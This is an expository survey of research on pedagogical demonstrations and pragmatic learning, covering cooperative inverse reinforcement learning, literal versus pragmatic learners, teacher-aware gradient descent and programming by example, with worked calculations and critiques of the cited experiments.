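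A teacher's choice of route can also help show her goal. For example, a teacher might start in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, with a possible goal in each top corner. She wants the left corner and can reach it in two steps, either up and then left or left and then up. A noisy agent that wanted the right corner could easily go up and then turn the wrong way, but it would rarely start by going left. Going left first is therefore better evidence that she wants the left corner, and Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher who follows their formula will prefer that route.

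They recruited 60 participants for each of two online experiments to test whether people do this. In the first, players moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. A player could reach a goal near the top right by going right and then up, but at first they would seem to be heading for another goal in the lower right corner. The second group took the less ambiguous route to each such goal in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group. The second group also swerved more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

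The second experiment used coloured tiles. Stepping on a yellow tile ended the round and earned points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions, and players lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. Players in both groups knew which colours were safe. Those who were only playing took efficient routes to the yellow tile. Those who were showing wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles instead of white ones, and went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. On average they returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those who were only playing. There was no penalty for crossing extra safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

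Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Overall, it still recovered the true rewards better from the demonstrations meant to teach, because a detour over orange tiles is evidence that orange is safe whatever the reason for the detour.

The algorithm had some help, though, because Ho and colleagues did not let it assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Without that restriction, a literal learner that watched someone walk back and forth over orange tiles might have concluded that orange tiles are worth points, and the most enthusiastic teachers might have misled it the most.

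### Accepting a worse result in order to teach

In this model, Ho and colleagues wrote the teacher's desire to be understood into the formula. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives that desire from the teacher and learner's shared interest in what happens after the demonstration.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that infers from someone's behaviour that she wants coffee may start wanting coffee itself, when it should want her to have it. Second, the robot assumes it is watching an expert act efficiently. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do when something goes wrong.

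A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game has two players, a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of a starting state and of a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities behind the draw, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both see the current state $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward,

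$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The human teaches and the robot learns because a robot that knows $\theta$ will earn more reward for both of them. Neither player receives any reward for teaching or learning itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Before the human acts, the robot treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

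Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

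The robot can be a literal learner here. Someone acting only for herself would make one of each only if she valued them exactly equally, so a literal robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes the right choice. A robot that expected teaching would infer, more accurately, that $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554. But it would make the same products, so the whole gain comes from the human's change of behaviour.

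Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would in isolation isn't always part of the best joint strategy, even when the robot expects an expert. They illustrate this with a simulated navigation task. An efficient demonstration took the robot straight to the point with the highest reward, and the robot learned little except where that point was. An instructive demonstration also passed through a second point of high reward, which gave the robot a better estimate of the whole map. They conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour when they want to communicate.

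They also show that the best joint strategy need only depend on the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$. This makes it much easier to compute than in most games where players have private information. But calling this strategy the best assumes that the human and the robot could agree on their strategies before the human learned $\theta$. A person and a robot that meet for the first time have no such agreement, so each has to guess how the other will interpret its actions.

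### Learning from what the teacher didn't do

One way to make those guesses is to start with literal behaviour and let each side adapt to the other in turn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe this for cooperative inference, a game in which the shared reward depends on how accurately the learner infers $r$. If all rewards and demonstrations are equally likely beforehand, the learner and the teacher at level $k$ follow

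$$p_k^{\text{learner}}(r \mid d) \propto p_k^{\text{teacher}}(d \mid r)$$

$$p_{k+1}^{\text{teacher}}(d \mid r) \propto p_k^{\text{learner}}(r \mid d)$$

The first line is Bayes' rule, scaled over the possible rewards. The second is Ho and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 1$, scaled over the possible demonstrations. The literal teacher and literal learner are at level 0. The pedagogical teacher at level 1 adapts to the literal learner, and the pragmatic learner at level 1 adapts to her. (Milli and Dragan call this learner a "pedagogic robot".)

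In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach her destination equally well by either route. She takes the pavement if the grass is off limits. If the grass is allowed, a literal teacher takes each route half the time.

Suppose she takes the pavement. She was certain to do this if the grass is off limits and had a probability of 1/2 if it is fine, so a literal learner's belief that the grass is off limits rises from 1/2 to

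$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If she had walked on the grass, the learner would have been certain that the grass is fine.

Suppose a pedagogical teacher wants to convey that the grass is fine to walk on. A literal learner would believe this with probability 1 if she walked on the grass, and 1/3 if she took the pavement. She chooses in proportion to these probabilities, so she takes the grass 3/4 of the time and the pavement 1/4. A pragmatic learner that sees such a teacher on the pavement believes that the grass is off limits with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4), which is 4/5. Another round of the same reasoning raises this to 6/7.

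| Level | Chance that the teacher walks on the grass, if it is fine | Learner's belief that the grass is off limits, after seeing her on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |

The belief keeps approaching 1, but slowly, and passes 95% only at level 9. It rises much faster with a more careful teacher. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, the pedagogical teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed, which corresponds to a very large $\alpha$ in Ho and colleagues' formula. A learner that knows this can be certain that the grass is off limits after seeing her on the pavement once. Her choice of route then works like a signal, although she and the learner never agreed on one.

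People make the same kind of inference from language. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who tells you that she ate some of the pizza in the fridge. This would be literally true if she had eaten all of it, but then she would have said "all", so you expect to find some left. Taking the pavement is like saying "some" because it is compatible with both possibilities, and a pragmatic learner infers something from the teacher not choosing the more informative alternative.

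Suppose the learner has to say whether the grass is fine, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. At every level in the table, it answers "fine" if it saw the teacher on the grass and "off limits" if it saw her on the pavement. Literal and pragmatic learners are therefore equally accurate: 75% with a literal teacher and 87.5% with the level 1 teacher. The pragmatic learner does have a more accurate idea of how sure to be, which could matter if, for example, a learner asks a question whenever it is less than 75% sure. The pragmatic learner can then skip a question that the literal learner would ask. In tasks with more possibilities, the two learners can also give different answers.

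All this depends on the teacher being as pedagogical as the learner assumes. A person who isn't thinking about the robot will take the pavement half the time when the grass is fine, and a pragmatic learner will then be 80% sure of something false, where a literal learner would be 67% sure. (Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mismatch is never less costly than reading a pedagogical teacher literally.)

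A learner doesn't have to decide in advance which kind of teacher it has. Ho and colleagues (2020) distinguish instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A father who ties his daughter's shoes slowly, with exaggerated movements, is doing both. Ho and colleagues suggest that an observer could infer at the same time what someone wants and whether she is trying to communicate it, although they concentrate on simpler cases.

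### People who know that somebody is teaching them

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) tested the two benefits separately in human learners. Ho and colleagues played each of the 464 recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, half of them from players who had been showing, to new participants. Some participants were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The others were told nothing about teaching. Four people watched each recording, two with each instruction, making 1,856 viewers in all. All viewers then judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous.

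The model behind the experiment differs a little from the 2016 version. The demonstrator now plans one step at a time, and her reward for each step is

$$R(s,a,s') + \kappa\,\big[\,b'(r) - b(r)\,\big].$$

$R$ is what the demonstrator earns in the game, $b(r)$ and $b'(r)$ are a literal observer's belief in the true reward function before and after the step, and $\kappa$ is how much she cares about showing. She can therefore weigh the points she would lose against what the observer would learn. A sophisticated observer assumes she is planning this way. In simulations, demonstrations meant to teach and sophisticated observers both led to more accurate beliefs.

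Both helped people too, but the better demonstration helped more. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high if the demonstrator had been showing (p < 0.001), and 1.14 times as high if the viewer believed she was (p < 0.05). (Ho and colleagues describe these as increases in accuracy, but their type of regression gives odds ratios.) For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the better demonstration would raise this to about 78%, and the instruction to about 73%.

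Even that smaller effect may not come from reasoning about the teacher's intentions. If it did, the instruction should have helped most when it was true, on recordings of people who were really showing. Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two factors, so they had no evidence of this. The instruction may simply have made viewers pay closer attention. It also raised their confidence by about 3.6 points on a scale of 100. An interaction between effects this small would be hard to detect, so the result doesn't rule out that people interpreted the demonstrations pragmatically, but it also doesn't separate this from other reasons why they might have done better.

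### Simulated robots that learn to recognise their own goals

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on artificial agents. They paired each of two teachers with each of two learners in a simulation where robot arms arrange three blocks. The 35 possible goals, including stacks and pyramids, are defined by which blocks are close together and which are on top of which. As in the earlier example with three blocks, one movement can serve several goals.

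The teachers first learned to reach the goals through reinforcement learning. The literal teacher, called "naive" in the paper, got a reward for arranging the blocks correctly. The pedagogical teacher got an additional reward of 1 whenever it reached a goal and could then infer that goal from its own trajectory using Bayesian inference.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues placed a red block next to a green one, with a blue block further away, and had a literal teacher and a pedagogical teacher each demonstrate two goals: "blue beside red" and "all three together". The literal teacher carried the blue block to the red one both times. The pedagogical teacher did something similar for "all three together", but for "blue beside red" it carried the red block to the blue one, away from the green. Across 500 situations sampled from a list of ambiguous cases, demonstrations of two different goals ended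 in the same result 64% of the time with the literal teacher and 9% with the pedagogical teacher.

A learner then trained with one of the teachers, repeating the following steps:

1. The teacher picks a goal and demonstrates it without naming it.
2. The learner infers the goal, using its own policy in Bayes' rule.
3. The teacher tells it whether the guess was right. If it was, the learner keeps the demonstration to learn from.
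4. The learner tries to reach the goal it inferred and learns from the attempt by reinforcement learning.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' "pragmatic" learner goes through the same steps, but also gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal it inferred and can recognise that goal from its own trajectory. "Pragmatic" usually means that a learner makes assumptions about why the teacher chose the demonstration. This learner makes none, so "self-recognising" would be a more accurate name.

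The table shows how often the learners inferred the teacher's goal and how often they could reach goals themselves. It also gives the product of the two rates, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use to measure how well learners infer a goal and then reach it. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds (an appendix gives the number as ten).

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Product, 100 per goal | Product, 500 per goal | Product, 1,000 per goal |
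|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher, literal learner | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Literal teacher, self-recognising learner | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical teacher, self-recognising learner | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the two changes together raise the product fourfold, but with 1,000 they raise it only from 0.70 to 0.82. The training procedure probably explains much of the difference. The learner keeps a demonstration only if it guesses the goal correctly, so wrong guesses slow its learning of the task. Because it infers goals with its own policy, slower learning then leads to more wrong guesses. With plenty of demonstrations, its guesses eventually improve even without the two changes.

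One hundred demonstrations for each of 35 goals makes 3,500, far more than most people would give a robot, so "few" is relative here. With 10 per goal, the same combination still did best, but none of the learners mastered all the goals. All four combinations also received the teacher's feedback on each guess, so the comparison between them is fair, but the results don't show how well such a learner would do without it. The product equals the true rate of inferring a goal and then reaching it only if the two are independent. If some goals are hard both to recognise and to reach, the true rate would be higher than the product.

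### What the extra reward teaches the learner

The rise from 0.15 to 0.52 stands out in the table because it occurs with a literal teacher. That teacher isn't trying to convey anything, so the learner can't be gaining from an intention to teach.

The learner probably gains because the extra reward encourages it to act differently for different goals. If its policy gives the same actions similar probabilities under "blue beside red" and "all three together", applying Bayes' rule to those actions barely separates the two goals. When its behaviour is more distinctive, the learner can use its policy as a model of the teacher and separate the candidate goals more sharply, as long as the teacher moves roughly as the learner would.

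With 100 demonstrations per goal, the extra reward raises the rate of correct inferences by 30 percentage points with the literal teacher and by 20 with the pedagogical one. One would expect the opposite if the learner were using the teacher's pedagogical choices. With 1,000 demonstrations, the rate rises by 4.7 points with the pedagogical teacher and 0.7 with the literal one, but these gains are small, and each of the rates behind them has a standard deviation of between 1 and 2 points.

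Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that neither their teacher nor their learner models the other's policy, and they leave adding such models to future work. The teacher acts so that its goals would be clear to itself, and relies on the learner being similar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clearer demonstrations and clearer policies help a learner, but weak evidence that modelling a teacher's intention to teach helps.

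Their learner may miss part of what the demonstration of "all three together" conveys. Suppose it sees the teacher carry the blue block to the other two. A pragmatic learner in the usual sense could reason that a pedagogical teacher who only wanted blue beside red would have carried the red block away from the green, so she must want all three together. The same reasoning supports the inference that the grass is off limits. The self-recognising learner doesn't reason this way deliberately, but it might learn to do some of this by accident, because it trains on the teacher's demonstrations and its policy may gradually come to resemble hers.

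*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), an earlier, shorter paper by the same group, came closer to the usual meaning. Its agents draw two balls from a bucket. Some sequences of orange and pink balls achieve a goal, but most of the balls are purple, which is no use for either goal. If the learner sees five demonstrations in a row that would be improbable for someone drawing at random, it concludes that the teacher is choosing on purpose and that the purple balls don't matter. Pairing this learner with a pedagogical teacher gave the best results. But the detection rule was hand-coded for a toy task, and a literal teacher would presumably avoid purple balls too, because they don't help it reach its goal. The rule therefore detects that the teacher is acting on purpose, but not necessarily to teach.

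### Using a separate network to predict goals

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also compared the self-recognising learner, which infers goals through its own policy, with a separate neural network that predicts the goal from a demonstration. They trained the network on the same numbers of demonstrations, labelled with the correct goals. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, the network identified the right goal 46.2% of the time, and the learner did so 69.2% of the time. With 1,000, the network was almost as accurate as the learner, at 82.0% against 84.7%. With 1,000 of the literal teacher's demonstrations per goal, the network was still less accurate, at 68.2% against 76.0%.

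This favours reusing a policy over building a separate component, at least when demonstrations are scarce. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the separate network learns only from demonstrations, while the learner also practises the task itself for millions of steps, and what it learns about moving blocks improves its inferences. Much of the advantage also depends on the extra reward. With 100 demonstrations per goal from the literal teacher, the separate network identified 38.4% of the goals, while the ordinary literal learner identified 30.9% using its own policy.

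Reusing the policy for inference also means that other changes to the policy can affect inference. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues added behavioural cloning to the learner's training, it could still reach 52.5% of the goals, but its rate of correct inferences fell to 2.3%, about chance level for 35 goals. They explain that cloning altered the action probabilities that the inference relied on. A separate inference network would avoid this problem and could also handle an unlimited number of goals, whereas the Bayesian method has to compute a probability for each goal.

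Neither method models the teacher as choosing among possible demonstrations. Milli and Dragan tested whether modelling this choice helps by giving the same coloured-tile recordings to two learners, one that expected teaching and took the choice into account, and a literal one that did not. The learner that expected teaching did no better, even when the people in the recordings were trying to teach. The result could differ for a teacher-aware learner that knows more exactly how its teacher picks each example.

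## Learning from which examples a teacher chose

In the coloured-tile recordings, a learner could only guess which routes a player had considered and rejected. If the teacher instead picks an example from a list the learner can see, the learner can compare it with every example the teacher didn't pick.

*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A row has four cells, and the teacher is thinking of an unbroken run of filled cells. There are ten such runs. She shows the learner that cell 2 is filled, then that cell 3 is. Four runs fit: cells 2–3, cells 1–3, cells 2–4 and the whole row. A literal learner gives each a probability of 25%.

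A pragmatic learner also considers what else the teacher could have shown. If she had meant the whole row, she could have followed cell 2 with cell 4, which would have left two possibilities instead of four. Her choice of cell 3 therefore counts against the whole row. Pu and colleagues calculate a probability of 31% for cells 2–3, 28% for cells 1–3, 21% for cells 2–4 and 19% for the whole row. The two runs of three cells differ because the order of the examples also matters. The pragmatic learner is still far from certain, but it now favours cells 2–3, while the literal learner considers all four possibilities equally likely. In the earlier example of the pavement and the grass, both learners always gave the same answer.

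### A helpful teacher and an unsuspecting learner

The calculation for the row of cells needs a complete list of hypotheses. A neural network or a regression model has no such list, only a set of adjustable numbers $w$ that it improves a little with each example. Let $\ell_x(w)$ be its error on example $x$, and $g_x(w)$ the gradient of that error, which points in the direction where the error rises fastest. The learner takes a step the opposite way,

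$$w' = w - \eta\, g_x(w),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. This is stochastic gradient descent, and the examples usually arrive at random.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, add a teacher who already knows the target $w^*$ and picks each example. After one step, the learner's squared distance from the target is

$$\|w' - w^*\|^2 = \|w - w^*\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_x(w)\|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle w - w^*,\, g_x(w)\rangle.$$

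Liu and colleagues call $\|g_x(w)\|^2$ the difficulty of the example and the product in angle brackets its usefulness. A difficult example produces a large correction, which may overshoot the target, while a useful one produces a correction that points towards it. The teacher picks whichever example leaves the learner closest to the target, so it favours easy but useful examples. As the learner approaches the target, its gradients shrink and difficulty matters less. When the teacher taught a learner to tell handwritten zeros from ones, it started with easy digits and gradually moved to harder ones.

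Under a condition on the error function and the data, the learner provably never converges more slowly with this teacher than with random examples. If the teacher can make up examples instead of picking them from a pool, the number the learner needs can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the accuracy required. In experiments with artificial data, handwritten digits and small photographs, learners generally converged faster with a teacher. They did less well when they drew at random from the examples the teacher had picked than when they followed her order, so the order mattered too.

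But this learner doesn't model its teacher, so it would take exactly the same step if a computer had drawn the example at random.

### Adding a step for the rejected examples

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) keeps the helpful teacher and changes the learner. At each step, the teacher receives a random batch $D$ of examples. The learner tells her its prediction for each one, and she picks the example $c$ that she estimates will bring the learner closest to the target. She assumes that the learner is naive and will take the ordinary step. The learner knows that she chooses examples this way.

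It can't reproduce her ranking exactly, because it doesn't know the target. So it first takes the ordinary step, to $\tilde w = w - \eta\, g_c(w)$, and uses $\tilde w$ as a stand-in for the target when it estimates how helpful each example would have looked to her:

$$U(x) = 2\eta\,[\ell_x(w) - \ell_x(\tilde w)] - \eta^2\|g_x(w)\|^2$$

It then assumes that she picks example $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x' \in D} e^{\beta U(x')}}.$$

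This softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann policy, except that the teacher is choosing among examples instead of movements. Finally, the learner takes a second step, which adjusts $w$ so that the teacher's actual choice becomes more probable:

$$w' = \tilde w - 2\beta\eta^2\Big[g_c(\tilde w) - \sum_{x \in D} q(x)\,g_x(\tilde w)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the gradient of the chosen example minus the average gradient the learner expected. If the chosen example is typical of the batch, the second step is small.

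Suppose the learner has to learn a single number $w$, which starts at 0 and has a target of 2. Each example pairs an input $x$ with the correct answer $2x$. The learner predicts $wx$, and its error is half the square of the difference. The learning rate is 0.1, and the batch contains two inputs, 1 and 0.5. An ordinary gradient step would move $w$ to 0.2 with the input 1, but only to 0.05 with the input 0.5, so the teacher picks 1.

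A naive learner stops at 0.2. A teacher-aware learner with $\beta = 10$ calculates that the teacher had a 55% chance of picking this example. At 0.2, the chosen example's gradient is −1.8 and the expected gradient is −1.19, so the learner moves another 0.12, to 0.32. Roughly, it infers that the teacher preferred the example with the larger correction, so the target is probably further away.

As in the Boltzmann policy, $\beta = 0$ means that the teacher chooses at random. The second step then disappears, leaving ordinary gradient descent. The learner expects the teacher to favour helpful examples if $\beta$ is positive and unhelpful ones if it is negative. A negative $\beta$ also reverses the direction of the second step.

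Yuan and colleagues prove a local improvement theorem about a single step. It has four conditions:

- The learner's own estimate $U$ also ranks the chosen example first.
- The chosen example is a better guide to the target than the runner-up $r$. Precisely, $\langle \tilde w - w^*,\, g_c(\tilde w) - g_r(\tilde w)\rangle > 0$.
- The gradients are bounded.
- $\beta$ is large enough.

The teacher-aware learner then makes no less progress in that step than a naive learner would. Their abstract describes the learner as "provably faster", but the theorem allows a tie. The proof also relies on making $\beta$ so large that the second step can't overshoot. When $\beta$ is very large, the learner is almost certain which example the teacher will pick, so her choice hardly surprises it and the second step shrinks towards nothing. The theorem therefore shows that the extra step can be safe, and leaves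 it to experiments to show how much it helps. (A second result extends the guarantee to the whole course of learning, up to a small error and under further conditions.)

### Simulated teachers, helpful and unhelpful

The experiments used batches of 20 examples and 20 random seeds per task. Some tasks were regression and classification on artificial data. In others, the learner adjusted the final layer of an image-recognition network or learned to judge which steps simplify an equation. In an inverse reinforcement learning task, the learner had to infer the reward of every square on an 8-by-8 map from single moves that the teacher picked. The teacher and the learner often described the same examples by different features, so the teacher couldn't just give the learner her own $w^*$.

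Yuan and colleagues report that the teacher-aware learner was converging within 2,000 steps, while a naive learner with the same helpful teacher had made only limited progress on most tasks. The teacher-aware learner had an advantage even when it compared the chosen example with only one random rejected example per step.

The teacher-aware learner sees more data than the naive learner, because it gets the whole batch with the correct answers instead of one example. To check whether this explained the difference in performance, Yuan and colleagues included a learner that averaged the gradient over all 20 examples. It had the same data as the teacher-aware learner and lacked only the information about which example the teacher had picked. It did almost exactly as well as a learner that used one random example per step, and much worse than the teacher-aware learner.

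That control is useful, but the teacher-aware learner may also have gained from taking longer steps. Averaging over 20 examples makes a step steadier without making it longer, and every learner had the same learning rate, 0.001. With $\beta$ around 10,000, the factor $2\beta\eta^2$ in front of the second step is 20 times the learning rate, so the teacher-aware learner could often move much further. In the example with one number, a naive learner with a learning rate of 0.16 would also have reached 0.32. When there are many numbers to learn, the second step can also change the direction of the move, which a higher learning rate can't do. But we don't know how much of the gain comes from direction, because the learning rate wasn't tuned separately for each learner.

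Yuan and colleagues also tried a teacher that always picked the least helpful example, though with the correct answer. A naive learner barely improved. A teacher-aware learner with a negative $\beta$ still learned steadily, because a teacher that avoids the best examples reveals which they are. In the example with one number, this teacher would pick the input 0.5 and take a naive learner only to 0.05. With $\beta = -10$, a teacher-aware learner would reach 0.21, slightly further than the naive learner got with the helpful teacher. But the researchers set the sign of $\beta$, so the learner didn't have to discover that its teacher was unhelpful. (A teacher that lied about the answers would pose a different problem.)

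### People choosing among ten arrows

Twenty university students then took the teacher's place. Each saw a 5-by-5 map with good, bad and neutral squares, next to a map of the learner's current beliefs. At every step, ten arrows appeared on randomly chosen squares, each showing the right way to go from there, and the student picked the arrow that seemed most helpful. Every student taught both learners on five maps, in random order and from the same starting point.

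The teacher-aware learner ended with more accurate estimates of the rewards, behaved more like an agent that knew the true rewards, and collected more reward (p < 0.01 for each). It did worse with people than with the simulated teacher, unsurprisingly, since its assumptions described the simulated teacher. People's choices evidently fit those assumptions closely enough to be informative.

Yuan and colleagues also paired the teacher-aware learner with a teacher that picked arrows at random. The learner then did no better than the naive one, and its results varied much more. It still saw all ten arrows, so access to the rejected ones alone can't explain the gain with human teachers. A random teacher often skips the best arrow for no reason, and the learner treats this as evidence.

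Milli and Dragan, by contrast, found no gain from expecting people to teach. The students had an easier job than the players in the coloured-tile game, who had to invent a whole route. The students picked one arrow out of ten, could see what the learner believed, and were told to make the most helpful choice. The students' results are good evidence for tasks like theirs and weaker evidence for less structured ones.

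The method's usefulness depends largely on whether the learner has access to the options the teacher rejected. When a user presses one of a robot's ten buttons, the other nine are the rejected options, and Yuan and colleagues suggest this kind of interface as a natural use for their method. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody has to provide correct answers for the rejected examples too. Even the version of the method that needs the fewest answers uses two per step instead of one, so if answers are hard to get, comparing learners by the number of answers would be fairer than comparing them by the number of steps.

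Outside such settings, the learner has to guess what the teacher considered. If a better example never occurred to her, its absence means nothing.

### Guessing a program from a few examples

In programming by example, a user specifies a program by giving inputs with the correct outputs, and the computer searches for a program that fits them, though usually many do. The computer can work out which other examples the user could have given, because she was free to pick any input.

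Pu and colleagues tested this with 17,976 programs that draw patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a 7-by-7 grid, with pebbles as the background. A user had a pattern in mind and placed one symbol at a time, and a robot guessed the whole pattern after each placement. Forty-eight people taught the same ten patterns to a literal robot and a pragmatic one. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22), or about five instead of eight based on the paper's regression.

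Participants' comments help explain why they needed fewer pebbles with the pragmatic robot. To show the literal robot where a pattern ended, they had to put pebbles around it. With the pragmatic robot, they could mark just two opposite corners. It would infer that the pattern stopped there, because the user would have marked corners further out if the pattern had been larger.

However, when a simulated pedagogical teacher chose each symbol to help a literal learner, the literal and pragmatic robots didn't differ significantly in the number of symbols they needed (p = 0.6, though with only ten patterns). Such a teacher leaves less for the learner to infer than people do, perhaps because people expect a listener to understand them. A pragmatic learner may therefore be most useful with teachers who are helpful but imperfect.

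A good prior can provide some of the same benefit as reasoning about the teacher's choices. Pu and colleagues built another robot that ignored those choices but favoured simple patterns, according to a rule they wrote by hand. With the simulated teacher, it needed 3.8 symbols on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic robot. The pragmatic robot's advantage is that nobody had to write a rule for this particular kind of pattern.

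Its calculation runs over every program and every possible example, which is impossible for most programming languages. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, do the reasoning during training instead. They start with two neural networks, one that proposes examples for a program and one that guesses the program from examples. For each training program, they sample candidate examples and rival programs, then keep the example that best separates the right program from its rivals. They train both networks on the results and repeat.

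The programs were regular expressions, which describe sets of strings, such as "a 4 followed by two or more As". If a user illustrates this pattern with a 4 followed by many As, the original network guesses "one or more As". The retrained network guesses "two or more", which is consistent with the inference that a user who wanted to allow "4A" would have included it.

Eleven people taught 340 expressions, giving up to ten examples for each. The retrained network found the right expression 66.1% of the time, and the original 43.4%. If every failed attempt used all ten examples, the published averages imply that people gave the retrained network about 6.9 examples per expression and the original 8.1. A third network, trained on 400 sets of examples written by people, succeeded 58.7% of the time, so the simulated examples were at least as useful for training as human ones.

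More training doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the method still brought a significant improvement when it started from a network trained three times as long. But the finished network has learned which programs tend to go with well-chosen examples, rather than calculating what else the user could have said. The difference may not matter to a user as long as her examples resemble those in training.

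### Do language models assume that somebody chose the examples?

People usually choose the examples they put in a prompt to make a point, and a language model could learn from that choice. Some work from 2025 suggests that models didn't always make good use of even the content of the examples. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that language models were poor at programming by example unless researchers fine-tuned them on similar problems. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a request whose wording was ambiguous but whose example settled the meaning. The model's programs all agreed with one another, and all failed the example. This is a single case, and newer models may well do better.

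The evidence is more favourable when models do the teaching. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) compares models' choices of what to teach with several strategies. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher that works out what the learner probably doesn't know yet. A model that chooses examples with a learner in mind might also be able to interpret another teacher's choices, but the experiments didn't test that.

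A direct test could adapt the design Ho and colleagues used with human viewers. Researchers would give a model the same examples twice, described once as a teacher's picks and once as random draws, and check whether the true description leads to better answers.

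## What happens when the learner misjudges how the teacher behaves

A learner that thinks a teacher chose its examples, when they were drawn at random, will see meaning in them that isn't there. A learner that makes the opposite mistake will miss some of what the teacher meant. Milli and Dragan proved which mistake is worse for any task in which the teacher and learner share the same payoff.

### Four pairings of teacher and learner

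Let $H_0$ be a literal teacher and $H_1$ a pedagogical one, and let $R_0$ be a literal learner and $R_1$ a pragmatic one. $U(H,R)$ is the payoff that a teacher and a learner get together. The theorem ranks the four pairings from best to worst, and the proof needs one line for each step down:

1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best possible response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with that teacher.
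2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because $H_1$ adapted to $R_0$ and so teaches it at least as well as $H_0$ does.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best possible response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with that teacher.

Of the four pairings of learner and teacher, the two mismatches rank second and last. A literal learner with a pedagogical teacher never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher.

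Besides the common payoff, the theorem assumes that the learner responds perfectly to the teacher it has in mind. The teacher can be irrational in any way, as long as adapting to the literal learner doesn't make her a worse teacher.

The earlier example, in which a robot sees someone on the pavement and wonders whether the grass is off limits, shows where the damage comes from. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the robot can ask first, which always gets it the right answer but costs 0.25. A literal learner that sees her on the pavement is 67% sure that the grass is off limits, so it asks. A pragmatic learner is 80% sure, so it doesn't. If the grass is as likely to be fine as not, the average payoffs are:

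| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical teacher | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| Literal teacher | 0.813 | 0.750 |

In the bottom right corner, the pragmatic learner skips a question it needed to ask. When a literal teacher is on the pavement, the grass is fine one time in three, and the learner gets all of those cases wrong.

Repetition makes the overconfidence worse. If the grass is fine, a literal teacher will still take the pavement three days running one time in eight. After those three days, the literal learner is 89% sure that the grass is off limits, and the pragmatic learner is 98% sure. A learner that expects the teacher to cross the grass whenever it is allowed is certain after the first day that the grass is off limits. If the teacher then crossed it on the second day, neither of the learner's hypotheses could explain both days.

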